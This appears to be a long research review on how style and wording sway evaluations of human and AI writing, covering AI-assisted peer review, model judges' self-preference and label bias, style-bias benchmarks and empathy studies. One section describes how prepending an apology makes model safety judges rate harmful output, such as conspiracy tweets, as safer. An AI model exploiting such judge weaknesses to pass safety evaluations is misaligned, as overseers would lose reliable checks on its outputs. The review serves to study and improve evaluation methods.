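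Wording could have played a part in the final decisions. Papers with one AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers with only human reviews, and 4.9 points more likely if their other scores were borderline. An area chair, the senior researcher who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, might find a fluent review more persuasive. But the AI-assisted reviews also tended to give higher scores, which would help a paper even if the area chair never read the text. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing papers that received the same set of scores, including the one from the AI-assisted review. Any remaining difference in acceptance would have to come from something other than the scores, possibly the text.

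### The AAAI survey of labelled AI reviews

People did rate the reviews themselves at AAAI-26, another large AI conference. All 22,977 papers that reached full review got one AI review, written by a system built on GPT-5, in addition to the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,834 responses to a survey of authors, reviewers and area chairs. Respondents rated individual reviews on nine criteria by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2.

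The AI reviews did better on six of the nine measures. Their largest leads were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points that the respondent hadn't considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54). They did worse on overemphasizing minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

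The conference labelled the AI reviews, so all respondents knew which ones they were, and enthusiasm or hostility towards AI could have affected every rating. The survey was also voluntary, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. Nobody adjusted the ratings for style. Respondents often complained that the AI reviews were too long, but the length may also have made the reviews look more thorough, another criterion on which they were rated higher.

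The reviews also differed in more than prose, because human reviewers rated the papers while the AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. An author may resent a human review that recommends rejection and rate it harshly, but has less reason to resent an AI review that only lists problems. This fits the finding that authors favored the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and area chairs did.

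The overall averages also mix these groups in different proportions. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. Suppose that authors gave every review 0.5 points and everyone else gave every review 1 point. The AI reviews would then average 0.86 and the human ones 0.67, a lead of almost 0.2 points without anyone preferring them. This can't explain the whole result, since authors on their own also favored the AI reviews, but it could have inflated or reduced the overall differences.

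Only 13.8% of the reviewers and area chairs who responded agreed that an AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of a paper, while 55.6% disagreed.

### Comparing reviews without judging their prose

One way to avoid the problem of style is to ignore the text of the reviews and check how well their scores predict acceptance. Baumann and colleagues did this for 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one human review and at least one that Pangram labelled as fully AI-generated. Given a random accepted paper and a random rejected one, the average human score was higher for the accepted paper about 82% of the time, and the average AI score about 71% of the time. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 80% and 75%.

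This suggests that the human reviewers' scores were more informative, but style may still have had an indirect effect. The area chairs read the reviews before making their recommendations. If they recognized the AI-generated ones and gave them less weight, the AI scores would predict the decisions less well even if those scores were just as accurate about the papers.

The studies differ in what changed along with the wording, and therefore in what they can show about it:

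| | What was judged | What else differed | Sensitivity to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | Papers, by AI | Very little, apart from the strength of some claims | Yes, to how confident a paper sounds |
| Baumann and colleagues | Papers, by AI | Replies to the first review, invented content | Can't separate it from content |
| Hazra and colleagues | Abstracts, by people | Choice of details, individual editing | No clear effect of who wrote the draft |
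| Russo Latona and colleagues | Papers, by people with or without AI help | The reviewer, and perhaps the verdict itself | Can't tell |
| Biswas and colleagues | Reviews, by people | AI label, length, content, missing scores | Can't tell |

### Rewriting both human and AI reviews

No one seems to have published a blind comparison of human and AI reviews after putting both through a rewriter. The closest is an experiment at the NeurIPS 2026 conference, which Baumann and colleagues describe. The organizers randomly assign volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with a language model they can use freely, or with more structured AI help. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which group they came from. Random assignment keeps the results from being skewed if lenient reviewers are keener on AI, and hiding the groups keeps labels from influencing the area chairs. But the design as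 described doesn't put the reviews into a common style, so the area chairs may still recognize AI prose or simply like it.

Rewriting reviews without changing their verdict seems feasible. *PeerReveal* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written reviews, used an AI to rewrite 1,810 human reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each rewrite with its original and judged 91.2% faithful. The rewrites kept the reviewer's overall judgment in 99.5% of cases and, on average, 95.4% of the reviewer's main reasons. Faithfulness ranged from 97.9% for machine learning reviews to 86.7% for reviews from the journal *Nature Communications*. A model did the checking, so it may have missed some errors.

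Most of the unfaithful rewrites dropped a detail, such as a citation or a correction to a particular line. Suppose a reviewer writes, "Baseline is from 2021, pls rerun with a newer one. Eq. 4 has a sign error. Otherwise I like it." A rewriter might turn this into "The paper is promising but should include a more recent baseline." This keeps the verdict and the main reason but omits the sign error, so someone rating reviews for usefulness would give it a lower score. If human reviews contain more of these small corrections than AI reviews do, the rewriting would favor the AI.

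Rewriting might not hide the source for long either. When Baumann and colleagues had Claude review their 60 papers, the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in the reviews of 22% of them. A rewriter can easily replace the phrase, but an area chair who reads the same generic question about one paper after another may still work out where it came from. Human reviewers would also stay partly recognizable, since Wang and Luo could still link many rewritten reviews to the reviewers' own papers.

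Comparing single reviews would also miss some of what makes a set of reviews useful. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.81 for human reviews. The gap grew when the researchers looked only at the weaknesses and questions, so similar summaries don't fully explain it. An AI review might win every one-to-one comparison even though a second AI review of the same paper adds less than a second human review would.

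With a modest extension, the NeurIPS design could measure the effect of style. The organizers could remove the scores, give some area chairs the original reviews and others rewritten versions, and afterwards ask them to guess how each review was written. One set of reviews would then provide the as-written gap, the same-style gap and a check on the blinding.

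## Do model judges change their verdict when style changes?

Model judges change their verdicts when only the style changes, and replacing two words can be enough. But rewriting doesn't reliably make them fairer. In one experiment, a full paraphrase made judges favor their own wrong answers more than they had with the original texts. Most of this research compares one model's text with another's, and only a few experiments included human writing.

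### Two rewrites with opposite effects

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) measured self-preference using a reading test with known answers. Five models read stories and magazine articles of about 4,200 words, answered multiple-choice questions about them and gave a reason for each answer. Each model then judged its own answers against those of the other models. The researchers kept only pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and discarded verdicts that changed when they swapped the order of the answers. They call self-preference harmful when the judge picks its own wrong answer over another model's right one.

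The larger models were better judges overall but worse at spotting their own mistakes. DeepSeek-V3, for example, should have won 66% of its comparisons but judged itself the winner in 73%.

In a separate prompt, the researchers asked the judges which of the two answers they had written. In the harmful cases, the correlation between claiming an answer and preferring it was 0.63, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Mahbub and Feng therefore tried to make the judges' own answers harder to recognize. In this invented example of their changes, the question is why a sailor left the ship.

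| | Judge's own answer (wrong) | Rival's answer (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Fear. The text mentions his trembling hands. | Illness. The doctor sends him ashore. |
| Two synonyms | Fear. The text notes his shaking hands. | Unchanged |
| Paraphrase by the judge | Unchanged | Illness. The text mentions that the doctor sends him ashore. |
| Crossed reasons | Fear, with a reason written by the rival | Illness, with a reason written by the judge |

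Replacing two words in the judge's answer reduced harmful self-preference in the five original judges, and also in four more:

| Judge | Chose the right answer over its own wrong one | After the synonyms | Recognized its own answers | After the synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
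| GLM-4.5 Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The synonyms probably didn't work simply by making the answers worse. Human annotators saw no difference in quality across 500 pairs, and the same edits affected the original judges much less when those judges compared two other models' answers.

It is less clear that the judges improved because they recognized their own answers less often. Mistral Small improved the most, although it had rarely recognized its own answers before the edit. The edit also makes judges reject some of their own correct answers, because they pick their own answers less often. Over all pairs, six of the nine judges became more accurate, but DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

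When Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style, the judges got better at identifying their own answers and chose their own wrong answers more often. The researchers had expected this more thorough rewrite to work even better than a less thorough one.

### Whether agreement takes over

The researchers think a judge relies on agreement when the style cues are gone. The answers then differ mainly in which option they defend, and the judge picks the option it had chosen before. This would also explain the better recognition, since a model can guess that it wrote the answer it would give now. Agreement might also explain part of the 0.63 correlation, because a judge that agrees with an answer could both prefer it and claim it as its own without using the style.

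But agreement alone doesn't explain why the bias rose above its original level. Before the paraphrase, the judge had two reasons to choose its own answer, agreement and familiar style. Removing the second should have reduced the bias or left it unchanged. Perhaps the rival's original style had been an advantage. Or the paraphrase may have weakened the rival's answer, for example by dropping a supporting detail from the story. Only the rival's answer was paraphrased, and the model that paraphrased it had got the question wrong. Mahbub and Feng describe quality checks for the synonyms but not for these paraphrases, so unintended changes could explain some of the increase.

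The crossed experiment tests whether a judge is influenced more by agreement with an option or by familiar writing. If agreement mattered more, a judge would stay with its own option even when the rival had written the reason for it. But the three stronger judges became more likely to choose the rival's option when they had written the reason for it themselves. The two weaker judges became more likely to choose their original wrong option when the rival had written the reason for it.

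Mahbub and Feng conclude that stronger models prefer their own writing, even when that goes against their own earlier choice. The crossed answers still contained style cues, so this finding is compatible with their explanation of the paraphrase result but doesn't show what judges do when those cues are missing.

The crossed results might not involve self-preference. Strong models probably write more convincing reasons than weak ones. If so, a judge that picks the better-argued answer would tend to choose its own reasoning if it is a strong model and its rival's if it is a weak one, which is what happened. Giving the crossed answers to judges that wrote neither would test this.

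### Bias or difficulty

A judge might choose its own wrong answer only because the question is hard. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks that one just as often, it has no special preference for its own. They repeated the reading test with three of the same judges:

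| Judge | Probability of choosing its own wrong answer | Another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 points |

Only Llama 4 Scout, the strongest of the three, shows self-preference, and its self-preference is much smaller than the 35.3% suggests. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The remaining self-preference can still be large in some cases. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B was 23 points more likely to choose its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers.

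### Restyling both answers

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers to general requests, instead of only one, in an "attractive" or a "humorous" style. DeepSeek-V3 was neither a judge nor a competitor in this test. The paper measures bias as the share of comparisons a judge awards to its own answers minus the share that a panel of other models awards to them. In a check on 100 questions, the panel agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.

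| Judge | New style | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Attractive | 3.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attractive | 18.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 points | 5.9 points |

The bias fell but didn't disappear. Chen and colleagues suggest that the remaining bias may come from the content.

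Some of the fall could also come from how they measure bias. Suppose the weaker model is the judge and flips a coin, so it awards itself 50% of the comparisons. If its answers deserve to win 31% of the time, its bias is 19 points. If DeepSeek-V3 then improves those answers so that they deserve to win 43%, the bias drops to 7 points, even though the judge is still flipping a coin.

Small judges can behave like this. Qwen2.5 0.5B had a bias of 41.7 points by this measure. When Roytburg and colleagues tested it on the same benchmark, it picked the worse answer about half the time, whether that answer was its own or another model's. This may also be why Chen and colleagues found less self-preference in larger models, while Mahbub and Feng, who looked only at questions the judge had got wrong, found more.

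The rewriting experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Rewriter | Text rewritten | New style | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahbub and Feng, synonyms | Another model | The judge's own answer | Two words changed | Fell |
| Mahbub and Feng, paraphrase | The judge | The rival's answer | The judge's | Rose |
| Chen and colleagues | Another model | Both answers | Attractive or humorous | Fell, but not to zero |

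The tasks also differed, and agreement probably matters more for a question with one right answer than for a request with many good responses. Still, it seems wise to normalize both sides and to use a rewriter that isn't also the judge. Having the judge rewrite a human text in its own style while leaving its own text alone would repeat the setup that backfired.

### Telling a judge which text is its own

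In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style altogether by having ten models each choose 20 story elements, such as events and characters, from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

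Without labels, the judges showed no clear self-preference after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and each judge's strictness. The average effect was close to zero among eight judges, and 0.18 points when the analysis included two more judges that gave almost everything similar scores. When the analysis let self-preference vary between judges, the confidence interval for all ten ran from −0.08 to 0.44 points, so a moderate bias remains possible.

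The researchers then told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or from "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points compared with the "other" label. Six of the ten judges gave higher scores with the "own" label and lower scores with the "other" label than they gave without labels.

Labels also affected scores after style normalization. Chae and colleagues had the ten models write 90 research proposals and normalized them with the prompt from Si and colleagues' 2024 study. On 1-to-10 scales, the "own" label raised the novelty score by 0.24 points, excitement by 0.21 and the overall score by 0.20, but lowered feasibility by 0.12.

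Who actually wrote the proposals made no significant difference. That doesn't show that normalization removed self-preference, because the researchers deliberately picked pairs of proposals that the judge had given similar overall scores without labels. Any bias in those blind scores had therefore already influenced which proposals they compared.

### Medical answers with and without names

Naming the authors had little effect in Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues' *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026). Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 clinical questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. For every answer, the researchers calculated

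$$\text{Answer Rank Bias} = \text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from its own model}$$

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive number means a model favors its own answer. The bias averaged 1.22 positions and was positive for all eight judges, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

When the researchers revealed the names for 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. Hiding names therefore doesn't protect against this kind of bias.

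Random mistakes can explain only part of the judges' bias toward their own answers. A judge that ranked at random would place its own answers at 4.5 on average, which would help a weak model and hurt a strong one. The two Qwen models wrote the lowest-ranked answers, so random mistakes could account for their bias. But Claude Opus 5's answers ranked highest, and it still placed them about one position higher than the other judges did.

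The judges might also apply different standards for a good answer. A model that treats a dosage warning as essential will include one in its own answers and mark down answers without one. It would then favor its own work even if it couldn't recognize it, and changing the style wouldn't remove that preference. Ansari and colleagues haven't finished comparing the rankings with physicians' judgments, so it isn't clear whether these judges or the others on the panel rank the answers more accurately.

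The results of the two label experiments are compatible. Chae and colleagues told the judge directly that a selection was its own, while Ansari and colleagues showed model names, which help only if a judge knows its own name. The medical answers were also ordinary prose, and if the judges could already recognize their own, names would have added little.

### Fifteen versions of one research idea

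*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether presentation affects how model judges score research ideas. Its benchmark, SciStyleBench, contains 15 versions of each of 600 ideas from machine learning conference papers. Three versions are controls: the original, a paraphrase and a plain version. Five change only the style, for instance by making the idea wordier, grander or more confident. Three change the substance by hollowing out the idea, adding a flaw or enriching it. The other four combine changes, for instance by presenting a flawed idea in confident language.

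The benchmark has three measures. The *Style Bias Index* (SBI) is the average size of the score change caused by style. If $J$ is the judge's score,

$$\text{SBI} = E\,\big|(J_{\text{styled}} - J_{\text{plain}}) - (J_{\text{paraphrase}} - J_{\text{plain}})\big|$$

The plain version cancels out, so this is just the average difference between the styled version and the paraphrase. The *Substance Recognition Rate* (SRR) covers pairs in which one version has better substance:

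$$\text{SRR} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the better version scores higher}}{\text{all such pairs}}$$

The *Adversarial Win Rate* (AWR) is the same fraction for pairs with a strong idea in plain language and a weak one in persuasive language. A good judge has a low SBI and high SRR and AWR.

The SBI is misleading by itself. A judge that gives every idea a 6 has a perfect SBI of 0, because style never changes its score. But its SRR and AWR are also 0, because the better idea never scores higher. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, came close to this when it also received background literature from the idea's field. Its SBI was 0.078, and its SRR and AWR were both 0.

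A high SBI can be misleading too. It counts random variation in a judge's scores. It also includes clarity, one of the five qualities scored, which style is supposed to affect. Clarity scores moved the most, by 1.185 points on average. If that figure covers the same judges as the overall SBI of 0.566, leaving clarity out would lower the index to about 0.41.

Style also changed which ideas would have made a shortlist. Ji and colleagues ranked the 600 ideas in each style and compared the top of each ranking with the top of the ranking for the plain versions. Membership changed by 4.6% in the top 5 and by 15.9% in the top 30. Scoring the plain versions a second time would show how much of this change comes from style and how much from unstable scores.

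### A judge with a style detector

Ji and colleagues also trained a small model to identify the style of an idea, estimate how far it departs from neutral language and warn the judge not to reward it. The judge itself stays the same, and nobody rewrites the idea. Averaged over three settings with different amounts of background literature, the results were:

| Judge | SBI, alone | SBI, with detector | SRR, alone | SRR, with detector |
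|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Average | 0.566 | 0.501 | 0.504 | 0.759 |

The average AWR rose from 0.554 to 0.899. The detector helped the judges notice substance, but the small improvement in average style bias came entirely from the two smaller judges, while the two larger ones became more sensitive to style. Perhaps the warnings made them use more of the scale, so their scores changed more in response to any difference in the text.

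Simply asking the judges to think about style before scoring hardly helped. It left the average SBI at 0.581 and the SRR at 0.551.

A language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the variants, and its style-only versions sometimes changed the content too. Human annotators found that the substance was preserved in 97.5% of the paraphrase pairs they checked, but in only 87.5% of the pairs with the most heavily hyped versions. A judge could have good reason to score some of those versions differently. DeepSeek-V3 may also write hollow or flawed ideas in a recognizable way. If the detector's training examples came from the same process, it might have learned to spot those patterns, and the gain in SRR could be smaller for ideas that people wrote. SciStyleBench also doesn't compare human ideas with AI ideas, so it can't show whether a style-aware judge would treat them equally.

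### Human texts against AI texts

*The human-authorship halo* compared human and AI writing. False authorship labels changed human readers' choices between passages by Queneau and GPT-4, and they affected model judges even more. Removing labels is therefore at least as important with model judges as with people.

In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models choose between human-written and AI-written discharge summaries from a German hospital. They showed each pair in both orders. When a verdict changed with the order, it changed towards the AI summary 2.6 to 13.8 times as often as towards the human one, depending on the judge. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards AI text.

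That interpretation is doubtful, because a judge that reverses its verdict when the order is swapped has chosen each summary once. If the researchers counted changes from the human-first order to the human-second order, a preference for whichever summary comes first would produce the same pattern. All six judges did agree with the experts less often when the human summary came second. For MedGemma 27B, the judge with the most lopsided reversals, agreement fell from 54% to 30%.

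In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two human annotators compared 30 pairs of texts and preferred the version with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold type, 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of five model judges chose the formatted version 17 to 40 percentage points more often. With only 60 human verdicts, the smaller differences could be chance, but the larger ones are less likely to be. The study compared formats, not human and AI authors, but its results matter for comparing human and AI work because AI answers often have more formatting. An evaluator can remove that formatting without changing the wording.

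Length is harder to remove. *The Unreliable Judges* compared 71 human experts with six model judges and found that the models favored AI answers, although neither group could reliably tell whether a human or an AI had written an answer. A test showing that judges can't identify AI text therefore doesn't rule out a bias towards it. The models' scores, unlike the experts', rose with length and varied vocabulary. Experiments that directly changed the models' internal activity also showed that wordiness was a major cause of the bias.

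They then paired the answers with the wrong questions. Long answers kept their high scores, but short ones didn't. Evaluators could run the same test on any model judge before trusting it with normalized texts, which may still differ in length.

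## When wording is part of the behavior being tested

In the bread example, the rewriter deleted "Great question!" from the AI's answer, as intended. If the evaluator had been testing whether the model flatters its users, the rewriter would have deleted the evidence.

Alignment evaluations often test behaviors that consist largely of wording. A model expresses uncertainty by writing "probably", refuses by writing "I can't help with that" and shows warmth by writing "that sounds exhausting". A rewriter that makes the tone uniform may remove any of these behaviors or add them. For example, one language model changed a reviewer's "interesting analysis" to a "thorough and insightful" one.

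Researchers sometimes remove such wording by hand to hide the source. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* deleted phrases such as "I am not a physician" from answers to patients. This is reasonable in a study of whose advice is better, but not in a study of whether a chatbot is honest about what it is. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (Burns, Bice and colleagues, 2026) compared how physicians and chatbots use medical disclaimers, so a similar deletion would have removed one of its outcomes.

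### How a rewrite can hide overconfidence

People are *calibrated* if they are right about as often as their stated confidence implies. Suppose that a mechanic and an AI model each diagnose 100 car noises, and each is right 70 times. The mechanic always says "probably", which readers take to mean 70%. The AI always says "definitely", which they take to mean 100%. These are invented examples of their answers:

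| | Mechanic | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| As written | It's probably the wheel bearing. | It's definitely the wheel bearing! |
| Rewritten in a direct style | The wheel bearing is causing the noise. | The wheel bearing is causing the noise. |
| Rewritten in a cautious style | The wheel bearing is probably causing the noise. | The wheel bearing is probably causing the noise. |

A standard way to score such answers is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. For the original answers,

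$$\text{mechanic} = 0.7 \times (0.7 - 1)^2 + 0.3 \times (0.7 - 0)^2 = 0.21$$

$$\text{AI} = 0.7 \times (1 - 1)^2 + 0.3 \times (1 - 0)^2 = 0.30$$

In the direct style, the mechanic and the AI both score 0.30, because the mechanic now sounds as overconfident as the AI. In the cautious style, both score 0.21, because the AI gets credit for caution it never showed. Both rewrites hide the source perfectly, but they also hide the difference the evaluator wanted to measure.

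Some evaluators already score stated uncertainty separately. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated answers to health questions from Reddit in ten domains, including "Recognizes Uncertainty" and "Empathetic". Gemini 2.5 Pro got over 90% favorable ratings in nine domains. GPT-5 did so in seven, but not in "Recognizes Uncertainty" or "Empathetic". Physicians' replies did much worse than either model's in nearly every domain. If a rewriter had added a few hedges to GPT-5's answers, its score for recognizing uncertainty might well have risen, even though the model would have been no better calibrated.

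### Apologies and models that judge safety

Models usually apologize when they refuse a dangerous request, so a model judge may treat an apology as a sign of safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this with 11 judges, none newer than mid-2024. Specialists in safety annotation wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse material. The researchers grouped various models' answers into 2,303 pairs.

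They then made superficial changes to the answers. One change put "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" in front of the original answer. In one case, this refusal came just before tweets the model had written to promote the chemtrail conspiracy theory. Other changes added a fake source or a closing offer of help, or made the answer longer without changing its meaning.

In one test, each judge compared an answer with its own altered copy. Because the two are equally safe, the judge should call a tie. The score is the altered copy's net win rate, from −100 to 100. A more realistic test compared answers by two different models. The researchers altered all of one model's answers and measured how many points its win rate moved. These are the results for six of the judges:

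| Judge | Apology, against own copy | Apology, change in win rate | Longer wording, against own copy | Longer wording, change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −25 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −14 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −12 | −1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 8 | −1 |

Nine of the 11 judges preferred the apologetic copy by at least 39 points, and GPT-4 Turbo almost always did (the maximum given in the abstract is 98%). The effect was much smaller when the answers also differed in content, but a 15-point shift would still turn a 45% win rate into 60%. The distortion should usually be smaller in practice, because the researchers added an apology to every answer. If one model apologizes in 20% more of its answers than another, the shift might be about 3 points.

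Length hardly mattered in the realistic test. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence that model judges favor long answers, since the longer wording added no information and the judges were assessing safety. The order of the answers had the largest effect, up to 29 points, but evaluators can deal with that by showing judges each pair in both orders.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried panels of judges that decide by majority vote. The best was a trio of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which they chose partly because the last two had opposite order biases. The trio was much harder to fool than most single judges, but apologies and order still affected it. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B both favored apologetic copies, by 46 and 66 points, so together they could outvote Command R Plus.

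Checking a judge against human verdicts may not reveal the problem. As Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out, if 80% of the safe answers in a dataset contain an apology, a judge could agree with people just by looking for apologies. Larger models generally agreed with human annotators more often than smaller ones, but they weren't consistently harder to fool.

Normalization could help with this bias. If the question is whether an answer contains dangerous material, a rewriter can delete the apologies from both sides and leave the chemtrail tweets. But this works only if the rewriter keeps the right parts. If it deletes "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" as boilerplate, nothing remains of a proper refusal. If it tries to reconcile the apology with the tweets, it might drop the tweets and turn a harmful answer into a safe one.

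### Comparisons of moral judgment

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's and undergraduates' explanations of why ten acts were or weren't wrong. The acts ranged from robbing someone at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers chose the best human answers from a class of 68.

GPT-4's answers were at first much longer than the students', so the researchers asked for at most 600 characters. The new answers averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'. The researchers also corrected grammar in both sets of answers and removed phrases such as "In my opinion", which opened almost all of GPT-4's answers.

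The 286 American adults in the final sample compared the answers without knowing that an AI had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the human answers, but not as more compassionate. Only seven participants suspected an AI. When the researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, the typical participant correctly identified the chatbot's answer in seven pairs out of ten. About 70% said the answers differed in word choice, and the same share mentioned length.

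So the editing didn't hide the source from people who were looking for it. The ratings were probably close to blind anyway, because hardly any participants suspected a chatbot. Participants today might suspect one from the start.

Removing "In my opinion" also made GPT-4 sound surer of its moral views. That may not matter much when the topic is robbery, but it would spoil a test of whether a model presents contested moral views as opinions or as facts.

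*Discerning What Matters* (2025) likewise found no model significantly worse than people on any of five aspects of moral reasoning. But a model can use the same kind of moral language whatever the dilemma. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), models' explanations had nearly the same profile across six very different dilemmas. A judge who reads one answer at a time wouldn't notice this similarity.

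Replacing the lofty vocabulary could show how much it contributes to the ratings, but it might also remove reasons. For example, GPT-4 called the robbery a violation of the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". A plain rewrite might be "he threatened the man", which leaves out the claim about rights.

### Comparisons of supportive replies

AI replies usually get higher ratings for empathy than replies by health professionals. The meta-analysis *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* found significantly higher ratings for AI in 13 of 15 studies from 2023 and 2024.

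The best-known of these is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, by Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023). They took 195 questions that physicians had answered on Reddit and had ChatGPT answer them too. They removed statements such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" but didn't match the length, and the chatbot's replies averaged 211 words, compared with 52 for the physicians'. Health professionals preferred the chatbot in 78.6% of evaluations and rated 45.1% of its replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians' replies. The evaluators were also co-authors, and the study reports no test of whether they could tell the source, though they very likely could, given the difference in length.

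Ayers and colleagues checked whether length explained the result by looking only at the longest quarter of the physicians' replies. The chatbot still won, but by a smaller margin, with 62.0%. This is a weak control, because a physician's reply needed only about 62 words to be in the longest quarter, while three quarters of the chatbot's replies had at least 168.

Later researchers controlled length better. In *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media* (2024), Chen, Parsa and colleagues told three chatbots to stay within the physicians' average of 125 words. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues hired people with a psychology background to answer 101 posts by people seeking support, and gave the AI models a limit of 150 words, which some exceeded. The table shows average lengths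 and empathy ratings, but the ratings are comparable only within the same study.

| Questions | AI model | Words, human | Words, AI | Empathy, human | Empathy, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 52 | 211 | 2.15 | 3.65 |
| Cancer, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | 125 | 136 | 2.43 | 3.17 |
| Cancer, 2024 | GPT-4 | 125 | 140 | 2.43 | 3.28 |
| Cancer, 2024 | Claude | 125 | 198 | 2.43 | 3.62 |
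| Emotional support, 2026 | GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 234 | 3.71 | 4.18 |
| Emotional support, 2026 | Llama 3.1 70B | 234 | 147 | 3.71 | 4.14 |
| Emotional support, 2026 | Qwen2.5 | 234 | 166 | 3.71 | 4.20 |

The AI still led in every row. In the 2026 study, two of the models wrote much less than the people and still got higher ratings, so length can't be the main reason there. The cancer study is weaker evidence because it matched only average length. The physicians' replies varied far more in length than the chatbots', so many individual pairs must still have differed in length.

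Other evidence on length is mixed. In *SENSE-7* (2025), message length had no significant effect on how empathic users found the AI, while in *Empathy AI in healthcare*, longer replies got higher ratings for compassion.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) tried to reduce differences in style by selecting texts that sounded human. From a collection of advice to a friend facing a breakup, it used the 50 human and 50 GPT-4 texts that earlier readers had found most human-sounding. GPT-4 had been asked to sound human. In two experiments, participants rated GPT-4's advice higher than the human advice for overall quality (4.02 against 3.58 out of 5 in the first experiment), for recognizing the friend's feelings and for wanting to help. Ratings of whether the writer seemed to share those feelings showed no clear difference.

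The AI therefore kept its lead on most measures after this selection too. But the researchers selected texts rather than rewriting them, and the human texts still sounded more human than GPT-4's. The selection could also have favored either side. For instance, if typos and bluntness make a text sound human, the researchers may have picked some of the less careful human advice.

### What makes a reply seem warm

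*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) separated the effect of the text from the effect of the label. In it, 1,454 people saw replies from the 2023 study, labeled correctly or incorrectly. Empathy ratings, out of 5, were as follows.

| | Labelled "physician" | Labelled "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's reply | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician's reply | 2.58 | 2.33 |

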